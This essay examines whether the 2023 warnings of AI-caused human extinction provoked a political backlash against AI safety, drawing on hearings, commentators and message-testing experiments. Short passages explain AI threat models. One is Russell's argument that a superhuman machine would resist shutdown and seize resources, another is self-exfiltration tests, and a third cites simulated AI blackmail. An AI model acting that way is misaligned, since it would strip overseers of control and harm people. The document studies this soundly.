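# Did the 2023 Warnings of Human Extinction from AI Provoke a Backlash Against AI Safety?

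## The warnings of 2023

AI safety is research and campaigning to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The gravest risk it addresses is that a future AI system might kill all human beings or permanently take power from them. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect sufficiently capable machines to take control. For decades, few people outside a small circle of researchers and philosophers paid much attention to this risk. Between March and November 2023, some of the world's leading AI researchers and the heads of several companies building the technology said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Some of them asked for a halt to the most powerful systems.

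The warnings quickly gained attention, but they also provoked opposition. Critics, including some inside AI safety, have since blamed them for the field's political defeats in 2025. Both sides of that dispute tend to conflate two claims and a demand. The first claim is that AI could cause extinction, which implies no particular probability. The second, stronger claim is that extinction is likely, or that machines capable of causing it will arrive soon. The demand is that companies stop development, or that governments allow it only under licence. People can think extinction possible and still oppose a pause, and they can want licences for reasons unrelated to extinction.

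### The pause letter

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By then, Google and Microsoft were racing to put similar systems into their products. Later in March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

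The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI output, and legal liability for harm. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the institute did not want a ban on AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

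The letter's demand was specific, but its account of the danger was much less so. The signatories wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and losing control of civilisation. The letter does not contain the word "extinction" or a probability.

Many signatories had other worries. *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports interviews with a sample of early signatories about their motives (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). One prominent signatory, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testified under oath at a Senate hearing that May that he had signed "spiritually, not literally" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He thought a pause was unrealistic, but he wanted to draw attention to unreliable systems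 that companies were releasing to a hundred million people at a time. He guessed that AI with the general abilities of a human might be fifty years away. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many experts expected a catastrophe, or even of how many wanted the pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for some twenty years that superhuman AI would be lethal, wrote in TIME magazine at the end of March that the letter asked for far too little. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum excerpted and debated his article under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. If development went ahead, he wrote, "everyone will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), with no exception for militaries. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, lowered year by year, and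 a register of every specialised chip sold. Governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", he wrote, even in a country that had not joined the agreement. Of the texts of 2023, his made the most confident prediction and the most sweeping demand.

Geoffrey Hinton gave his own warning on 1 May, having left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, then 75, had done much of the basic research on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. He also worried about convincing fakes, lost jobs and "bad actors". He thought scientists should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it, but he did not propose a law or treaty.

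### From the Senate to Bletchley

On 16 May a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Marcus, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear, Altman said only that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

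Altman's request was more specific than his warning. He proposed a federal agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself out of its owner's computers. He said the easiest way to decide which models need a licence would be a compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, but he preferred a test of what the model can do. He meant the scheme for future systems and wanted to spare small companies and open-source developers. He rejected a pause for a fixed period. Montgomery opposed a new agency and argued for regulating particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself.

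Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pressed Montgomery on how she could oppose an agency, and the Democrat Peter Welch said he had concluded that the country needed one. Nobody on the panel took up the pause. "Nobody's pausing", said the Democrat Cory Booker, and Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Altman said one danger of regulation was that it might slow American industry and let China overtake it. A sympathetic senator was therefore already using competition with China as an argument against a moratorium two weeks before the year's best-known statement about extinction.

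That statement appeared on 30 May. It was a single sentence, introduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural networks, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. A preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) explained that the statement was kept short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it was meant to "open up discussion". Its supporters wrote in an announcement post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to make the subject more respectable to discuss.

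Read strictly, the sentence means that a risk exists and deserves priority. It contains no probability, date or policy, which is presumably why people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The press release made a slightly stronger claim. Its headline likened the scale of the risk to that of nuclear war, while the signatories had compared only the priority each should receive.

By 25 July Blumenthal no longer took warnings of extinction to be about unemployment. He opened the next hearing on AI by speaking of "potentially even human extinction", and said he saw bipartisan agreement forming on standards that included licences for high-risk AI development (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, focused on a nearer danger. His company had studied with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people make biological weapons,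 and had found that existing models could supply some of the knowledge those people lacked, though unreliably. Extrapolating, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would supply all of it within two to three years. This was the most precisely dated warning the senators heard that afternoon, and so the easiest to check later. He asked for mandatory safety tests before release. Bengio said that he and others had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now thought it might be a few years or a few decades away. He asked for licences.

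The British government brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Their joint text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or failures of control. Although it shares the concern about catastrophe published in TIME magazine, it does not include the demand to stop, or mention extinction, a pause or licences. It endorses a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The governments agreed to study the risks together and meet again. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, which its ministers told the UK Parliament was the world's first, and Bengio was to lead an international report on the science.

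### Why extinction seemed possible

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, explained the reasoning behind the warnings at the July hearing. Engineers used to understand how the AI systems they built worked. To train a modern system, a computer adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the output is good, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goal the system has, if any. It may pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Russell gave the example of social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms did so by manipulating users and polarising societies.

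As long as people are more capable than the machine, they can notice such a fault and switch the machine off. A machine that surpassed people in every relevant respect might foresee being switched off. Almost any goal would give it a reason to prevent that, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off, and a reason to acquire money, computers and influence. The argument does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious. Yudkowsky added that engineers normally learn from their failures, but that a first failure of this kind would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

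People could also cause a disaster by using AI as a weapon. This was Amodei's concern. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also included bioweapons in the list of dangers he sent to reporters, according to *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023).

All this supports the claim that extinction is possible. To think it likely, one must also believe that such machines are coming, that methods of controlling them will not be ready when they arrive, and that nobody will hold the machines back in the meantime. The people who gave the warnings disagreed widely on these points. Russell told the senators that language models like ChatGPT were only a piece of the puzzle, and he expected researchers to eventually develop provably safe AI. Yudkowsky thought that solving the problem could take thirty years and that the world was not on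 course to have that much time.

### Who the parties were

AI safety researchers supplied most of the arguments. Some worked at universities or at nonprofits such as Hendrycks's, and many worked at companies building the AI systems they worried about. Much of their funding came from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources and had come to see AI as one of the main threats to the future.

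Effective altruists disagreed about the warnings. In the forum debate on Yudkowsky's article, one member had shown it to four friends outside the movement and reported that one of them now favoured drastically slowing AI down, while another accepted the need for safeguards but found the article overwrought. Another member expected it to damage the movement's credibility and "just alienate people". The debate also included a warning that if a few years passed without disaster, people would conclude that the alarm had been false and would be harder to rouse the next time. One commenter, who was frightened of AI himself, called the idea of bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky was being frank about what enforcing a ban would mean, and one cited Israel's air raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which had started a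 war. The fear of a backlash is therefore about as old as the warnings and predates the defeats of 2025, but it is not evidence of what caused them.

Another group of critics focused on the harm that AI was already doing through biased decisions, false information, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Its best-known members include the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Their work on the dangers of large language models is the pause letter's first reference, but they rejected the letter, arguing that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from what companies were doing now. They wanted more regulation of AI, unlike the accelerationists, who wanted much less. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, holds that technological progress, especially in AI, should go as fast as possible.

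The AI companies did not share a common position. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while competing to build the systems it was about. Meta's leaders did not sign it. IBM accepted rules on how AI is used but opposed creating a new agency. Marcus warned the senators that large firms might welcome burdensome rules because only they could afford to comply. Suspicion of the AI safety cause also grew for other reasons, including the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days.

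By the end of 2023, governments had adopted much of the vocabulary of AI safety, and licensing had supporters in both American parties. In early 2025, the US government dropped the language of safety. Altman testified in the Senate again that May, and Fortune (2025) compared his testimony with what he had said in 2023. He had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but now he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Altman had signed the extinction statement, so it is hard to attribute his change of mind to revulsion at other people's alarmism. It is less clear whether such revulsion explains the government's change.

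## The backlash argument and what would show it true

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who studies how journalists cover technology, gave the fullest statement of the backlash argument in two reviews for Techdirt. In December 2023, before the government changed course, she wrote in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that the campaign about extinction "may backfire" the following year. Twelve months later, she reported in *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash* that it had backfired.

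### The argument as its proponents make it

In Weiss-Blatt's account, the turning point came in February 2023, when a New York Times columnist published his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. She says news outlets then competed for frightening headlines, drawing on the two open letters, and in June TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Politicians began to consult the people who had made the most extreme statements. Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture, who had said he did not expect people to survive the century, proposed a global "kill switch" for AI to the House of Lords. Weiss-Blatt also counted half a billion dollars in funding from EA organisations since 2014, and a year later put the total at $1.6 billion, including a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million to the Future of Life Institute.

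Her 2024 review also argues that frightening claims win support for strict rules, and that the officials who listened come to regret it. One of her cases is the European Union's AI Act, whose lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, said the regulatory bar had perhaps been set too high. Another is SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most capable models. Academics and start-up founders united against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. She ends with a "vibe shift in Washington", where Donald Trump's nominees seemed less inclined to listen to predictions of doom.

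The forecast counts in her favour, because she made it while governments were still adopting the vocabulary of AI safety. She also hoped it would come true, since she wanted a "reckoning". SB 1047 is her strongest example, because people did organise against a bill that AI safety groups had backed. The AI Act is a weaker example, because the EU was already negotiating it when the pause letter appeared, and much of it has nothing to do with extinction. She describes a change of mood in Washington but gives no evidence of what caused it.

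Weiss-Blatt makes a somewhat different argument in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), a primer written with the policy analysts Thierer and Barkley. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics argue soberly. The signs of panic, in their view, are apocalyptic language, constant allusions to films such as The Terminator, calls for sweeping controls, and silence about the drawbacks of those controls. They write that "Rhetoric has a cost", meaning that officials will believe the warnings and stifle useful inventions. So in May 2024 they feared that the warnings were working, which fits with a backlash only if officials were persuaded first and regretted it later.

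Other commentators thought the AI safety movement had already lost. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that it had probably peaked with the pause letter (Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?*, 2024), and he dated its death to May 2024 (The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, 2024). His evidence was a plan from a Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer, which called for federal money for AI research and an American lead in the technology. That same month, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) pointed to the companies, all of which had embraced Altman's belief in releasing AI quickly and widely. Both explanations would account for the defeat even if the warnings had put nobody off. If observers could see the defeat six months before Trump's election, the change of president cannot fully explain it.

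### Self-criticism from inside AI safety

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had seen a smaller reaction first-hand. He worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it listed possible misuses of its language model GPT-2 and at first released only part of the technology. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he wrote that every misuse on the list had since happened, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and with less effect than he had expected. Meanwhile, other groups had built and released models like GPT-2, partly, he thought, to "prove us wrong". He suspected there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had released GPT-2 normally.

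Clark applied the lesson to the debate of 2024. He wrote that people who think they are saving the human race tend not to notice how unpopular their proposals are, and that their actions "create and equip an army" of opponents. He had come to doubt proposals for licences and for a worldwide halt. GPT-2 is a useful case because the provocation was specific and the response came soon after. But people were reacting at least partly to the withholding of a model, and not only to a warning. Clark was also guessing when he claimed that there would otherwise have been fewer copies.

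Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, offers a more detailed mechanism in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). He argues that advocates tried to regulate dangers that did not yet exist. Such rules impose burdens immediately and bring benefits later, if ever. To win support for them, advocates have to describe a disaster vividly, and officials remember the disaster but forget the caveats. Leicht's example is AI-designed pathogens. He writes that some officials came away thinking the danger was more urgent than it was, and that advocates lost credibility when later studies suggested that current models posed little biological risk.

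He also explains how opposition can outlast its cause. Critics of SB 1047 largely kept opposing it after its sponsors made substantial concessions. They now know one another and have learned which attacks work, so they will oppose the next bill sooner. Leicht would have preferred advocates to focus on government institutes that test AI models, which met much less resistance. He concedes that his advice assumes the dangers will grow gradually. If advocates had only one chance to get binding rules, he thinks they should have pushed harder.

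Leicht's later essays give more weight to other causes. In February 2025, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he wrote that the mood had swung against Democrats and against technology regulation, and that people associated AI safety with both. That September, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he warned that a mass movement "creates ammunition" for opponents. Research on the radical flank effect suggests that militant activists can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart. Leicht doubted that it could, partly because the same donors might fund both. But ammunition helps only people who are already opponents, so this is a weaker claim than that the 2023 warnings created the opposition.

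Some critics who say a pause would "backfire" mean that it would make AI more dangerous, not that it would provoke a political backlash. Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that safety researchers would have only old models to experiment on and that developers would move to countries with laxer rules. Computer chips would also keep improving during a pause. If their performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it grows sixteenfold in a decade, and developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. No government imposed a pause, so these effects cannot explain the defeats of 2025. Belrose's one political forecast was that when to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue.

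Gabriel Alfour, who devised a campaign against superintelligence for the group ControlAI, thinks the problem is the opposite of what the self-critics describe. According to *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026), most members of the public and most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction, and AI safety organisations worry too much about looking respectable. People who never heard the warnings cannot have been put off by them, but a few hundred influential people who did hear them may be enough for a backlash.

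### The complaint from the left

Critics on the left make a separate complaint, that talk of extinction helped the AI companies. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, compares the companies with cigarette makers. When scientists linked smoking to disease, tobacco executives answered that more research was needed. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse, and play up future dangers so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look small. He says it also suits these executives if politicians believe that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

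As evidence, Kayser-Bril cites an American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021, neither of which lists the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the AI Act. This shows that a politician can voice worry about extinction and still be lenient with companies, but not that the worry caused the leniency. Also, no AI company organised the pause letter, which asked for new regulators and legal liability. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and used it.

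Opponents of regulation make part of the same case. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors quote François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who said that if you want people to think your work is powerful, it helps to make them fear it. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* says that those who gave the warnings may have been sincere but that others were exploiting them.

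The left's complaint is hard to reconcile with the backlash argument. If the warnings protected the industry from regulation, the industry had little reason to fight the people who gave them. Still, both could be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times. A firm might welcome talk of distant dangers in 2023 and resent it once legislators proposed to act on them. The complaint also includes the claim that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Researchers have tested this claim in experiments.

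### Cause, shape or pretext

"The warnings provoked a backlash" can mean at least three things.

In the *causal* version, the warnings created the opposition or made it much stronger. If the pause letter and the extinction statement had never appeared, some of the people who later fought AI safety would have stayed neutral or even supported it. Clark makes this kind of claim about GPT-2.

On the *shaping* version, companies and politicians would have resisted AI regulation about as hard without the warnings, but the warnings affected what they said and whom they attacked, so they aimed at safety institutes, limits on computing power and EA donors when they might otherwise have aimed at rules on bias or copyright. This would still be a loss for AI safety, even if total opposition stayed the same.

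On the *pretext* version, the opponents had their own reasons and would have attacked the same targets just as hard without the warnings. The warnings gave them embarrassing quotations, but they would otherwise have used arguments about China or the cost to small businesses.

Only the causal version would justify the conclusion that silence in 2023 would have prevented the defeats of 2025. If the shaping version is true, different wording or more modest demands might have reduced the damage to the AI safety movement. If the pretext version is true, the movement could have done little except prepare for a fight.

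### From warning to policy

The causal version requires four steps. First, prominent people warn of extinction. Second, some listeners decide that those people are unreliable or extreme. Third, these listeners, or others who can exploit their doubts, organise, raise money and lobby. Fourth, officials change policy because of that pressure. Evidence for one step does little to establish the others. A poll might show that the warnings irritated people who never organised, and a well-funded lobby might campaign for a policy that the president had already chosen.

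The warnings can also provoke opposition without losing credibility. A start-up founder might find them plausible, see that senators are taking them seriously, and fight a licensing law because it looks likely to pass. In that case the warnings provoke opposition because they succeed. Clark's army, which "seeks to fight for its rights", could be made up of such people. The mistake was to claim more than the evidence supported if people stopped believing the warnings, but if people believed them and feared their political consequences, it was to demand more than was politically possible at the time. More careful probabilities would not have helped in the second case.

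The three versions lead us to expect different things.

| | Causal version | Shaping version | Pretext version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opposition is weak before March 2023 and grows after prominent warnings | Opposition is older, but changes its vocabulary and targets after the warnings | Opposition grows when a bill, an election or a large investment is at stake |
| Stated reasons | Opponents cite the warnings early, and in private as well as in public | Opponents cite the warnings alongside older complaints | Opponents cite the warnings in public, and drop them when another argument works better |
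| Countries with fewer warnings | Little turn against AI safety | A turn against regulation, with other slogans and targets | Much the same turn |
| Repetition | New warnings recruit new opponents | The same opponents adopt new slogans and targets | No change beyond what the stakes explain |

It is hard to tell from timing alone whether the warnings caused the opposition. ChatGPT appeared four months before the pause letter and set off a commercial boom, so companies came to have much more to lose from regulation in the same months that the warnings spread. Opposition that grew during 2023 could be due to either. Opposition from before the warnings is more informative. One example is e/acc, a small movement that began in 2022, though the warnings could still have caused its later growth. It would also help to know whether particular opponents acted soon after a warning or only when a bill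 threatened them.

Opponents are trying to persuade, so the reasons they state may not be their real motives. A lobbyist whose client fears legal liability will talk about cults and science fiction if legislators respond well to it. Private letters, early drafts and changes of mind are better evidence of motive, especially from people who had nothing to gain.

The warnings were reported all over the world, but some countries heard more of them than others. If the causal version is right, Britain should have had a severe backlash, since its government hosted the Bletchley summit and put AI safety at the centre of it. In December 2024, however, Leicht called Britain an exception, where a new Labour government seemed to be keeping most of its predecessor's commitments. He thought the French government had made interfering with safety efforts a priority. France and Britain differ in many other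 ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it does not favour the causal version.

Campaigners renewed their calls for a pause in 2026, which offers a new test of the backlash argument. In March of that year, Leicht called a pause "bad policy and worse politics" in *Press Play To Continue*. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply, disputes his view that only the radical wings of the two American parties would support one. If the causal version of the argument is right, the new campaign should have created new opponents, not merely annoyed existing ones.

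### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Opponents of AI safety often call its supporters "doomers". Whether this shows that the warnings provoked these opponents depends on how likely they would have been to use the word anyway. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose you think it equally likely that the warnings caused a certain group's opposition and that they did not. If they did, the group will almost certainly say "doomer", with a probability of 0.95. If they did not, it will probably say it all the same, with a probability of 0.8, because the word is a handy insult. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the probability that the warnings were the cause once you have heard the word:

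(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

Your belief has moved from 50% to about 54%. Now suppose you start again at 50% and find a memo instead, written before any bill threatened the group, in which its founder says the pause letter was the reason for starting it. Such a memo might well not exist even if the warnings were the cause, so suppose its probability is only 0.6 in that case and 0.2 otherwise. The same calculation gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The memo is less likely to turn up than the insult "doomer", but it is much stronger evidence because it is three times as likely if the causal version is true, while the insult is only about 1.2 times as likely.

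Political slogans spread by imitation, so ten groups that copied the word "doomer" from one another provide little more evidence than one. If all ten had chosen it independently, and a single cause lay behind all of them, their use of the word would together raise the 50% to about 85%. A group that never said "doomer" would be more informative, and on the same numbers should lower your belief that the warnings had caused its opposition from 50% to 20%.

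## Experiments on extinction messages

In the causal version of the backlash argument, warnings of extinction put people off. Researchers can test this directly. They show some people a message about extinction, ask them about AI afterwards, and compare their answers with those of people who read something else or nothing.

A message can repel people, leaving them less worried about AI, or more hostile to regulating it, than if they had never seen it. This is easily confused with a message being weak, which means it moves people in the intended direction but less than another message would have. A weak message may win a movement fewer supporters, but it does not create opponents. To tell whether a message repels people, researchers need to know what they would have thought without it, which requires a control group or at least answers from the same people beforehand.

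### Whether the messages repel people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the largest study, reports three experiments with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom). The two researchers, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about harms AI causes now, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

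People who read about extinction became slightly more willing to believe AI could cause it. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The effects were small but in the direction the people who gave the warnings wanted.

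Those headlines did not include a demand to bomb data centres, but a smaller study from the spring of 2023 tested reactions to more extreme texts. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of such risks, showed seven real articles and videos to 350 Americans, 50 for each item, and questioned them before and after. Readers of Yudkowsky's article in TIME raised their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 11 percentage points, the largest increase for any item. Their concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, close to the 1.5 points for an article in The Economist and a CNN interview with Stuart Russell. A Fox News video had the smallest effect on concern, at 0.7 points.

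With 50 people per item, the ranking of the items means little. The study also had no control group, and some participants may have given higher answers the second time because they guessed what the researchers were interested in. Even so, if Yudkowsky's article had repelled the typical reader, the answers of the group that read it should have differed from those of the other groups, and they did not.

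The participants may have been unusually receptive. The Observatory recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A commenter on *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, which describes the group's earlier research, warned that people on Prolific tend to be liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific but balanced their samples for ideology.

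Warnings from 2023 still had an effect on readers three years later. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. To check that reading could change anyone's views in a single session, they gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet containing extracts from a 2023 paper on catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and two colleagues, a newspaper article about Hinton's departure from Google, and a 2025 Anthropic report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. The American and South Korean governments helped fund the study.

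Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the answers are if views changed than if they did not. Readers judged AI's overall effect on society less favourably after reading the extracts, with a factor of about 147,000. They also lost some of their confidence that testing can make AI safe, with a factor of about 37. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the main subject of the extracts. The researchers asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. This test also lacked a control group.

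In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke to a more committed audience at Harvard. He presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, and then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a questionnaire both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

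The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll that year. People put off by the book's title had no reason to come. Of the 129 people who answered the first questionnaire, 40 did not complete a matching second one, and these would include anyone who left in irritation. The survey suggests that an hour of argument can persuade curious newcomers, but it was very unlikely to detect a backlash.

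All these figures are also averages, which can rise even while a minority moves the other way. Participants in experiments also usually read a warning without the rebuttal it would nearly always meet in politics. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran four small, informal polls on arguments for AI risk and described them in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. One reader remarked that adding counterarguments had reversed the direction in which the arguments moved people, but the polls were too rough to prove much.

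### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

The left's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now had influential supporters. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which the scientific journal Nature made the same complaint and dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this complaint. If it is right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than people who have read nothing.

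On the whole, extinction messages did not reduce people's concern about AI's present harms. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points and was no longer significant after correction. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference just missed the usual standard of significance. When the researchers put the question to 4,800 new people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and indistinguishable from zero.

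The failed replication matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect on anything, three or four of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A single result that does not replicate in a larger sample is probably one of these false positives. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them.

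This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because their attention is limited and a committee can't devote the same hours to both rogue AI and biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Those effects can't be tested by showing headlines to volunteers. Historical evidence is also hard to interpret. Critics point out that investment in AI and talk of extinction grew together, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the boom and the boom caused the worry.

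Whether the complaint is true may not matter much to the question of backlash. Even if critics such as Bender and Gebru were mistaken about the effect of the warnings, they were still opponents, partly because of the warnings.

### How extinction compares with other messages

Messages about extinction do badly when people have to choose between messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about the risks of AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk; Blue State, a communications agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to do badly.

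The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They compared the messages using best-worst choice, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages drawn at random from the 18. The participant picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each participant saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

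Survey researchers like the method because it forces people to choose. Many people give nearly every message high marks when they rate them one at a time, but here they have to reject one in every four. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. A message picked as best and worst equally often scores zero.

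Messages about jobs had the highest average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

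Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a movement built around catastrophic risks might be "counterproductive", but their experiment cannot show this, because a participant's choices depend only on how the messages compare with one another. To illustrate, this table gives invented amounts by which each message changes support for regulating AI.

| Message | Change in support if every message helps | Change in support if some messages backfire | Position in the ranking |
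|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 points | +4 points | 1 |
| Children | +10 points | +2 points | 2 |
| Weapons | +6 points | −2 points | 3 |
| Extinction | +3 points | −5 points | 4 |

The third column is the second column minus eight points throughout. The gaps between messages are the same, so participants would make the same choices in both cases. The point also holds in the usual statistical model of such choices. If message *i* has strength *u*ᵢ, a person picks it as the best of four with probability

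exp(*u*ᵢ) / [exp(*u*₁) + exp(*u*₂) + exp(*u*₃) + exp(*u*₄)]

Adding the same amount *c* to every strength multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*c*), which cancels out, so no amount of this kind of data can determine the zero point. A negative score does not determine it either, because every question has one winner and one loser, so the scores must balance around zero even if all 18 messages win support.

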